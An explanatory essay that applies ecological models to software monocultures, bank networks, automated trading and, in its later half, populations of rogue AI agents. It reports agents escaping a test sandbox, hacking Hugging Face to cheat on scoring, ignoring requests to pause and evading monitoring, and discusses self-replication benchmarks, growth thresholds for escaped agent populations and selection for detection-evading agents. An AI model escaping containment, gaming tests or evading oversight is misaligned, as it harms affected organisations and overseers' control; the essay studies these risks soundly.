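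Ordinary risk management estimates how likely each computer is to fail. The comparison with crops suggests also estimating how likely computers are to fail together, which can be a serious problem even if every machine is well protected. But Slammer showed that diversifying software is a limited remedy. Rare software used to be safer, like rare trees in a tropical forest, because a worm probing random addresses seldom found it. According to Moore and colleagues, a worm as fast as Slammer could infect even a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so being rare no longer offers much protection.

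Variety also has drawbacks. Suppose an office uses three operating systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker knows about. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker can get into every computer is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the office used only one system. But the chance that the attacker can get into at least one computer rises from 10 to about 27 per cent, and a thief looking for one confidential file may need only one way in. Staff must also learn, configure and repair three systems instead of one.

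Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that a monoculture can be sensible because people make fewer mistakes when they configure a single system they know well. They recommended adding variety automatically, for example by having each computer arrange its memory differently, so that an attack that works on one machine only crashes the next. This keeps most of the convenience of a single system, but it does not help when the fault is in an update that every machine accepts.

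At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its protective software. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and because the software runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not receive the correction in the usual way, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

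Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. A disproportionate number belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

In ecological terms, CrowdStrike's software was a keystone. A rule limiting any one product to half of all machines would not have applied to it, because it ran on less than 1% of them. To notice the danger beforehand, a regulator would have had to ask which services depended on the software and what would happen to them if it disappeared. Paine answered that kind of question on the shore by removing the sea stars, but nobody would allow the same experiment with hospital software.

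The failure also shows a tension in the third premise. Defences have to spread quickly to help against a fast attack, but the faster they spread, the less time people have to discover that a defence is itself faulty. CrowdStrike now sends such files to small groups of computers first, which is safer but slower.

### Safer banks and a riskier system

The most direct attempts to apply ecology to a man-made system have concerned banks. Robert May, whose criterion linked complexity to instability, published *Ecology for bankers* with fellow ecologists Simon Levin and George Sugihara in February 2008, seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The paper discussed a study of payments between thousands of American banks, in which 66 banks accounted for three quarters of the value moved each day. Most small banks dealt mainly with a few large ones, much as specialised insects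 tend to visit flowers that many other insects also visit.

May, Levin and Sugihara criticized banks and regulators for spending far more effort on the risks of single firms than on the risks of the network, though they did not forecast the crash. Someone examining one bank at a time could find each one sound and miss the chance that the failure of one would bring down the others.

The 2008 crash made this question pressing, and in 2011 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and May studied it using simplified models in which banks lend to one another. If one bank fails, its lenders lose money and may fail too. Banks may also stop lending to protect themselves, which leaves others short of cash. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes their warning that "all the banks doing the same thing" can minimise the risk to each bank while maximising the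 chance that the whole system collapses.

For example, suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, to farms and to factories. Each year, each kind of loan has an 8 per cent chance of losing 6 per cent of its value and a 2 per cent chance of losing 12 per cent, independently of the other kind. A bank fails if it loses more than 5 per cent. In one version, one bank lends only to farms and the other only to factories. In the other, each bank divides its money equally between the two kinds. If one kind of loan then loses 6 per cent and the other loses nothing, each bank loses 3 per cent and survives.

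| | Banks specialise | Banks diversify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |
| Average number of failures per year | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Diversification more than halves each bank's risk. But the two banks now hold the same loans, so they always fail together, and the chance of losing both rises more than fourfold. Collins likewise writes in *Banking as an ecosystem*, a summary of Haldane and May's argument, that when banks are identical, the chance that all of them fail equals the chance that any one does.

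In the example, the second arrangement is worse if losing both banks costs society more than five times as much as losing one, which is plausible if people then have nowhere to borrow. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) gives the general result and suggests that regulators reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. Conventional supervision would miss this problem because each bank, judged on its own, does become safer.

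Other proposals also came from ecology. May compared the modular structure of many ecosystems with the 1933 American law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks, and supported simple limits on how much banks may borrow. Limiting one bank's borrowing also protects other banks, since a bank with a larger cushion against losses is less likely to pass them on.

This evidence is weakened by hindsight. Haldane and May wrote after the crash, when many economists were also studying contagion between banks, and a simple model can fit a famous event without correctly predicting the next one. Still, the crash gives little support to the constraint argument. Banks had rivals, creditors who could withdraw their money and a limited supply of capital, but these did not stop them from taking too much risk, and withdrawals made the collapse worse. Governments ended it with public money and guarantees,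 and American unemployment still reached 10 per cent the following year.

### Trading faster than people can react

Governments had days to decide what to do in the banking crisis, but automated trading can leave them no time at all. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall, and prices then recovered most of their losses.

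Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for much shorter events, in which a share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, some of which lasted 0.025 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The pattern of events changed at around this timescale, which they interpreted as a shift from a market of humans and machines to one of machines alone.

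Their explanation is a form of crowding. In their model, N traders watch recent price movements and each chooses among simple strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds can't consider much information, so they have only a few different strategies available. When traders outnumber strategies, many follow the same one by accident and buy or sell together. With 1,000 traders, their formula gives typical price swings of at least 144 units if there are 16 strategies, and about 31 if there are 65,536. The swings grow in proportion to N in a crowded market, but only with the square root of N in an uncrowded one.

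In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called these groups "cyber mobs". The model implies that adding more trading programs can make prices less steady unless the new programs use different strategies. In the model, a few programs with strategies opposed to the popular ones could make the crashes about ten times smaller. Every program might be working as its owner intended, so someone who looked for a mistake or a culprit behind each crash would miss the effect of many programs acting alike.

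The data also fit a simpler explanation, that many of these crashes come from single orders rather than a crowd. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied similar events and found that in at least 60 per cent of them, a single order accounted for most of the price change. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked at 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, including 444 in American Airlines shares on one day. The gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers had typically begun to widen beforehand. They think that traders had withdrawn their offers, so an order had to be filled at a much worse price. Either a person or a machine could cause such an event.

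Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms. But a shortage of offers explains many of the events without a special ecology of machines, and the crowding model has not been tested directly, because researchers can seldom see which strategy produced an order. It is better established that these events are too fast for people to intervene, whatever their cause. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of events had reversed completely within the next 100 trades.

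### Trading strategies as species

Another approach treats each trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. The physicist Doyne Farmer set out an early version in *Market force, ecology and evolution*. A successful strategy attracts money, but a fund with more money moves prices against itself whenever it trades. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) explains that this lowers the strategy's returns and eventually sets a limit, or carrying capacity, on how much money it can use.

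Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors buy shares that look cheap compared with their expected dividends, trend followers buy whatever has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Scholl and colleagues then calculated a community matrix, the table that May used for species, at a point where all three strategies earned about the same. Each number is the change in one strategy's return, in percentage points, when its own or another strategy's wealth changes by an amount equal to the whole market, so a shift of one hundredth of the market has one hundredth of the effect.

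| Effect on the return of | More money in noise trading | More money in value investing | More money in trend following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise traders | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Value investors | 26.6 | −10.6 | 22.4 |
| Trend followers | 11.1 | 15.2 | −19.3 |

The negative numbers on the diagonal mean that every strategy does worse as it becomes more crowded. All the other numbers are positive, so near this point the three strategies are mutualists. This surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. It happens because a strategy that grows too large distorts prices, and the others can profit from the distortion.

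How two trading strategies affect each other depends on the share of the money each holds, so a classification made at one split may be wrong at another. When value investors hold 55 per cent of the money, trend followers still gain from them but now reduce the value investors' returns, as a predator does with its prey.

In Scholl and colleagues' simulated market, trading itself also caused periods of violent price swings, whereas the theory of efficient markets holds that prices change only when new information arrives. Over 200 simulated years, how money was divided among the three strategies accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in how much prices fluctuated. The worst periods came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers still had plenty. A regulator who tracked the money behind each strategy as well as prices might therefore see the danger building up before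 the violent swings started.

Competition pushed this market towards balance, but extremely slowly, because skill is hard to tell from luck. Investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return divided by how much that return varies. If one strategy's ratio exceeds another's by D, an investor needs about (2/D)² years of results to be reasonably sure that the difference is real. Telling a ratio of 0.6 from one of 0.5 therefore takes about 400 years. In the simulation, the strategies' shares of the money were often still more than 20 per cent away from balance after two centuries.

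These results come from a simulated market with three strategies, none of which could evolve into something new. Testing them on a real market would require records of who traded with whom. Regulators can obtain such records, but most researchers can't, and Scholl and colleagues knew of only a few studies that had used them.

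## When would a population of AI agents grow rather than die out?

Slammer could spread from a single machine because each copy attacked alone and was as effective in a small outbreak as in a large one. AI agents can also work together, so a group might manage what no single agent could. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka published a model of how cooperation affects a population's growth. In the model, misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, use other people's computers to run more agents.

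### Additions and losses

A unit of the population is a running system that can help add more units. The population gains units by copying itself, starting other models on computers it has taken over, or recruiting agents that are already running. It loses units when agents use up their computing budgets, lose access to a machine, or get caught.

Suppose first that every agent works alone. In each round, lasting a time τ, an agent makes one attempt to add units. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. Over the same round the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The number of units, N, then changes at the rate

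dN/dt = N(κq − μ)/τ

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. If each success adds one unit and a fifth of all units disappear in each round, the threshold is 20 per cent. A population of agents that succeed 10 per cent of the time will shrink by a tenth per round, whatever its size. If agents worked alone, a laboratory that knew κ and μ could test one agent to find out whether a population would grow.

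### What collaboration changes

In the second version, all N agents make one joint attempt per round, and a success adds κN units. The condition for growth is the same as before, except that the probability of success, now written p(N), rises with N.

To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by some number B. If agents share their discoveries and avoid repeating one another's work, a population B times as large can therefore search one step deeper in the same time. The model assumes that each extra step solves a fixed share of the cases that had failed until then. This leads to

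p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a population that somebody has tested, p_ref is its probability of success, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failure becomes rarer as the population grows. Growth begins where p(N) reaches μ/κ, which the paper calls p_crit. Solving for the population gives

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

The paper's example assumes that a success adds one agent for each existing agent and that a fifth of agents disappear per round, so agents need a 20 per cent success rate for their population to grow. A laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. The collaboration gain is small, at 0.035, which means that doubling the population makes failure only 2.4 per cent less likely than before. Yet the threshold for growth is only about 463 agents.

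| Population | Chance of success | Expected additions | Losses | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 | −4.4 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 | +21 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 | +816 |

The agents in the bottom row are no more capable than those in the top row. A test with 16 agents would have shown a shrinking population, with no indication of how 1,000 would behave.

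Ecologists call this pattern an Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Allee. In 1932 he and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver lived longer in groups than alone. Slime from the fish removed silver from the water, so each fish in a group was exposed to less of it. In a weak Allee effect, individuals do better in larger populations, but small populations still grow. In a strong one, populations below a threshold die out. For example, isolated colonies of spongy moths near the edge of their North American range often disappear because males fail to find the few females.

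In the logistic equation, by contrast, growth per individual is fastest when a population is smallest. A strong Allee effect protects a community against newcomers that arrive in small numbers, though it evidently did not protect Guam, where at most ten snakes were enough to establish a population. It protects much less against newcomers that arrive in thousands, as AI agents can if a company launches that many at once.

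### A very sensitive threshold

Because β is small, modest changes in the other numbers move the threshold a long way. Each row below changes one number in the paper's example.

| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubled, to 0.07 | 86 |
| Tested group succeeds 15% of the time, not 10% | 90 |
| Success rate needed for growth is 25%, not 20% | 2,900 |
| Success rate needed for growth is 30% | 21,000 |

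This is encouraging for defenders, since removing agents 50% faster multiplies the threshold by about 45. It also means nobody can calculate a useful threshold without good measurements. Crawley and Tanaka used the closest data they found, OpenAI's published results for one, four and sixteen agents trying to produce working attacks on known software flaws. They fitted a separate curve for each of five settings of how long the model reasons, and β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. Putting the lowest and highest values into the example gives thresholds of about 1,780 and 88. Each curve rests on only three points, and the task did not involve adding any agents, so the fits are only a check that the formula is not obviously wrong and can't be used to locate a real threshold.

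The equation also describes the expected population, which can mislead when everything depends on one joint attempt. A population of 1,000 in the first table becomes 1,800 if the attempt succeeds and 800 if it fails. The average outcome is 1,021, but nearly four attempts in five fail. After nine rounds with two successes, about the usual number, only about 680 units are left. Most populations of 1,000 would therefore dwindle away, while a few became very large and raised the average. A typical population would start to grow only at about 7,800 units. The earlier example of lineages whose members all take a risk together shows the same effect. The effect is weaker when less is at stake in each attempt. If a success adds 5 per cent to the population and each round removes 1 per cent, a typical population starts to grow at about 530 units.

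### Scarcity, detection and crowding

Once past the threshold, the model population grows forever, because nothing it needs ever becomes scarce. Crawley and Tanaka note that κ could instead depend on N. As an illustration of what that would do, which is not in their paper, let κ fall in a straight line from its full value in a very small population to zero at K units, when nothing is left to take. Growth then requires

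p(N)(1 − N/K) > 0.20

With K at 100,000 and the other numbers as before, the population grows between about 480 and 36,000 units. With K at 10,000, it shrinks at every size, although the left-hand side narrowly misses the level needed for growth, peaking at 0.199 at around 1,100 units. Raising K by 5 per cent, to 10,500, allows growth between about 950 and 1,330 units. With K at 10 million, growth stops at about 5.3 million units.

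Resources do limit the population, consistent with the constraint argument, but the limit depends on how much hardware the agents can reach, how well they use it and how fast they lose it. The calculation doesn't account for how much of that hardware hospitals, banks or power companies can spare. The limit would be 36,000 whether the machines were idle or running an air traffic control system. Companies also raise K when they build data centres, without anyone asking how many unwanted agents the new total could support.

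The lower threshold also matters for getting rid of agents. If people shut down half of the 36,000, the population would grow back, much as rabbits did after each epidemic. If they removed almost 99 per cent, leaving fewer than 480, the rest would tend to die out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) holds that people would have to disable every copy. That would be right if each agent could spread alone, because the population would then have no lower threshold. Nobody has yet made the measurements needed to tell which case applies.

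Detection could restrain growth too. In the model, each agent is equally likely to be caught whatever the population size, but a larger population should leave more traces. Suppose the share lost per round rises steadily from 20 per cent in a very small population to 40 per cent at 10,000 units. In the original example, without scarcity, growth would then be possible only between about 870 and 2,000 units. This strong density dependence would require defenders to notice quickly and to remove more agents as they find more. If they react weeks late, the loss rate stays low while the population grows. A larger population can also put more effort into hiding.

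The last restraint comes from the agents' own difficulties in working together. Crawley and Tanaka examine three versions, using the numbers from their example:

- If agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful work grows more slowly than the population, the threshold can rise to about 1,700.
- If a shared channel or a central coordinator can handle only so much, useful work levels off. The threshold in their example is then about 550, but with a collaboration gain below about 0.026, no population of any size would grow.
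- If large groups get in their own way so badly that useful work falls, growth is possible only between about 760 and 2,610 units.

The third version would provide a natural ceiling, but only if the congestion is unavoidable. Unlike trees in a crowded wood, agents could avoid it by leaving some members idle or by splitting into separate groups.

The model also keeps the mix of agents constant, so it leaves out selection among differing copies. Its makers call it a toy theory and do not offer its numbers as forecasts.

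### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Some of the best evidence on how agents behave in large groups comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe the incident. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

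OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the agents involved had mistakenly received tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. On 8 July one of them left a request for help where others could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part by 13 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

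Crawley and Tanaka count this as an example of recruitment, and it was effective. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined the attack. But the case does not clearly show a growing population in the model's sense, because the recruits all came from runs that OpenAI had started. Numbers rose on 10 and 11 July as further sets of agents started work, then dropped on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish. The group resembled fish in a pond that a hatchery keeps restocking. We can learn something from its numbers about how readily agents join in, but little about whether they could have kept up the population by themselves.

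The incident is more informative about collaboration. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments whose results helped the others. OpenAI also found that agents divided up the work and pooled the computing power of runs that should have been separate. So the collaboration gain here was probably above zero, though neither account includes a measurement of it.

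Even that calls for caution. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for during the days METR investigated, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them. METR's staff had only six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI systems, which they warn may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Coordination did fail at times. OpenAI describes agents that clogged a shared queue and ignored requests to pause, as we would expect from the congestion version of the model. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

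For a long time, few agents were lost to detection. In late May, during earlier training, an internal team noticed agents passing messages. In late June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to an earlier version of the message board, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service they were using to communicate, and it went down. Engineers rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were using a new message board the next day. OpenAI did not discover what was happening until 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

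In ecological terms, the group was first interrupted when a resource it depended on collapsed. That resource belonged to the host, so the collapse that restrained the group also damaged the host. The interruption lasted only a few days.

Better monitoring might have done more. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tuned that system with the incident in mind, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar one. The agents were also running without the safeguards that apply to OpenAI's products. In later tests, the usual instructions and software reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

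Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but a population's loss rate also depends on how long agents are active before anyone discovers them.

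Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, reports that AI agents have broken out of the environments meant to contain them and have broken into other people's systems, but he classes full escape as still hypothetical. The model applies only if agents come close to full escape, since agents that remain on their developer's machines disappear when the developer ends the run.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

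Researchers have also tested directly whether AI systems can make working copies of themselves. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced an early test, RepliBench, which separately measures four abilities: getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. They judged that none of the five models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

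Models continued to improve, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compared them on 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. In terms of the growth equation, they were getting better at the first steps towards an addition but were still weak at avoiding losses. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. When it described the benchmark, AISI also cautioned that a model that passes every task separately may not be able to complete the whole process.

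*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process of self-replication and reported that existing systems could complete it. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because the systems had direct access to the machine that was to hold the copy. Air and colleagues removed that advantage in May 2026 by requiring agents to break into a second computer before setting up a working model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. In one trial, copies of a smaller model spread in turn through three further machines in different countries, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

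These success rates cannot be used directly in the growth equation. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different, freely available model, which succeeded at the same task only 19 per cent of the time. A population founded by the strongest agent would therefore consist mostly of weaker ones after the first round. When copies of the freely available model tried to spread to further machines with different flaws, they succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. The researchers also made the task much easier by building target computers with a simple flaw and no defences, and they told the agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few computers on the internet have the right processors, but they did not test whether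 agents could find them.

However, the success rate needed for growth could be far lower than the 20 per cent in the worked example. Air and colleagues report that each copy took between half an hour and an hour to make, and cite a survey in which companies typically took ten days to detect an intrusion. If a round lasts an hour and half of all copies survive for ten days, the population loses about 0.3 per cent of its members per round. If each success added one unit, agents working alone would need to succeed about once in 350 attempts. But the survey covered ordinary intrusions, and the owner of an expensive processor might well notice someone else using it sooner.

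A system that can copy itself may also never try. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to copy themselves, and note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Models have tried to copy themselves in other experiments, usually after researchers set up a situation that gave them a reason to. People could also supply the motive by deliberately releasing such agents. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reported in late October that Anthropic expects self-replicating AI soon, but considered the threat less novel than it seems.

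None of this shows that an existing population of agents is near the threshold for growth, and Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their model doesn't either. They worry that agents are being used in much larger groups than have been tested. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, while its published results for groups of agents on hacking tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled tests, and to measure how success changes, before running populations of a size that nobody has tried.

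## Does selection act on AI systems as on livestock or as on wild species?

In Crawley and Tanaka's model the mix of agents never changes, so a population can grow or shrink but can't evolve. Real agents would differ in how well they stay in operation and add copies. If the copies inherited that ability, it would spread. Which traits spread depends on who or what determines which systems leave copies. Farmers turned wild cattle into placid dairy cows by choosing which animals could mate, whereas at Lake Urana myxoma virus favoured resistant rabbits without anyone choosing which ones bred.

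### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit whatever made their parents succeed. These conditions don't require genes, so they can also apply to software.

| | Variation | Heredity | Differences in reproduction |
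| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Developers train many models, and users fine-tune some of them (train them further) | A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights | Developers build on some models and retire others |
| Agents | One model can run with different instructions, tools and memories | A copied agent can keep all three | Users reuse agents that do a job well |
| Prompts | People and programs reword them | Copies are exact | People and programs keep the wordings that work best |

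Prompts are the simplest case. Systems such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve them through repeated variation and selection, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Inheritance is weakest between successive large models, because a developer who trains a new one from scratch reuses data, code and experience but none of the old weights.

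New variation also has a different source in AI systems than in living things. Cells sometimes miscopy their DNA. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one mutation for every ten billion base pairs copied in *The Selfish Machine?*. A computer can check a copy against the original, so two copies of a model's weights may stay identical until a person or a program alters one of them.

Doolittle's selection by survival does not require reproduction, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve this way. If so, selection could act on a set of long-running AI services that kept altering themselves, even if none of them made copies of itself.

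### Would competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) reduced the argument to three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
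2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

The second step depends on competition. A company that lets an AI system place orders in seconds may beat a rival whose managers approve each order. The rival must then do the same or lose business. Armies face similar pressure. Hendrycks expects such competition to favor systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

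*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI system can behave selfishly without wanting power, for example by helping people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand.

Competition clearly favors cheap and capable systems, but less clearly favors selfish ones. Buyers would avoid a system that cheated its owner if they could detect the cheating. Whether selfish systems spread therefore depends on how often buyers notice harmful traits and on who bears the harm, which a formal model could help to work out. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for not offering such a model, although evolutionary biology and economics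 have many.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that Hendrycks had switched between two meanings of "natural selection". They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that selfishness is to be expected under blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants succeed.

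To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that Darwinian evolution is a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith imagines a space in which each dimension measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves or how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Most animals lie near the corner that holds the textbook cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses lie further away because they hardly vary, though they reproduce at different rates. Empires also lie further away because they grow and shrink without having clear offspring.

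AI development differs somewhat from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow from their rivals as well as from their own earlier models, so models don't have clear lines of descent, and developers can improve a system by redesigning it completely. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important factor to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By the same standard AI models are like livestock, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

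Developers can weed out models that seem selfish or deceitful, much as owners put down dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich point out that this doesn't make domesticated AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it built.

Breeders also get traits they never asked for. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, which leave many of the dogs struggling to breathe. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best. Much of the selection on AI probably works this way. If users prefer chatbots that agree with them, and developers keep the versions that users prefer, flattery will spread without anyone intending it.

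Hendrycks thinks competition will push developers to accept riskier systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries too, and both became safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costs helped to bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand a reactor.

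The comparison with aviation has another weakness. Plane crashes are widely reported and the victims are mostly the airline's own customers, so the airline loses business. The buyer of an AI system may never notice that the system misreports its work, and the harm may fall on strangers.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to switch off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors, which would not be blind selection. But such systems could harm people whether or not the selection was blind.

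### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the danger is closer. *Evolvable AI*, their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes nearly the same distinction under other names. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

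They argue that under ecosystem conditions, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra. A manipulator does not have to be clever. The rabies virus manipulates mammals, as their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

AI systems could also evolve much faster than animals because they can inherit what earlier versions learned. A blacksmith's children are not born with his strong arms, but a developer, or the AI system itself, can write a useful lesson into the weights, instructions or memory that the next version starts with. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

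AI systems can also take working parts from unrelated systems. A developer can add a skill with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merge two models into one. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Suppose getting past some defence takes three changes, each of which occurs by chance in one copy in a million and is useless without the other two. All three would occur together in about one copy in a billion billion. A system that found the finished code in a public code library could add all three in a single step. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and then look for code that provides them.

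Attempts to control a population can select for the members that resist control. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The same could happen with rogue AI agents. Suppose 1 per cent of them have a heritable trick for avoiding detection. Each sweep by defenders removes 90 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors multiply until the population recovers its old size.

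| Sweep | Evasive share beforehand | Share of all agents removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1% | 90% |
| Second | 5% | 88% |
| Third | 20% | 82% |
| Fourth | 56% | 68% |
| Fifth | 86% | 55% |

A defender who saw only the first two sweeps would think the method was working well. A sweep that caught every agent would leave nothing to evolve, which is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control of AI reproduction. The example assumes that the survivors always recover. If the agents need one another's help, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a thorough first sweep could leave too few to recover, and the evasive ones would tend to die out with the rest.

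### Are many breeders still breeders?

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a long reply to the April paper. The journal later published a shorter version as a commentary, along with a July response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Both sides accept that breeding differs from blind selection, but they disagree about which one current AI development resembles.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody has central control over AI, so its selection looks to them more like ecology than husbandry. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and companies, hobbyists and criminals want different things from it. A developer may select for docility, and a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention.

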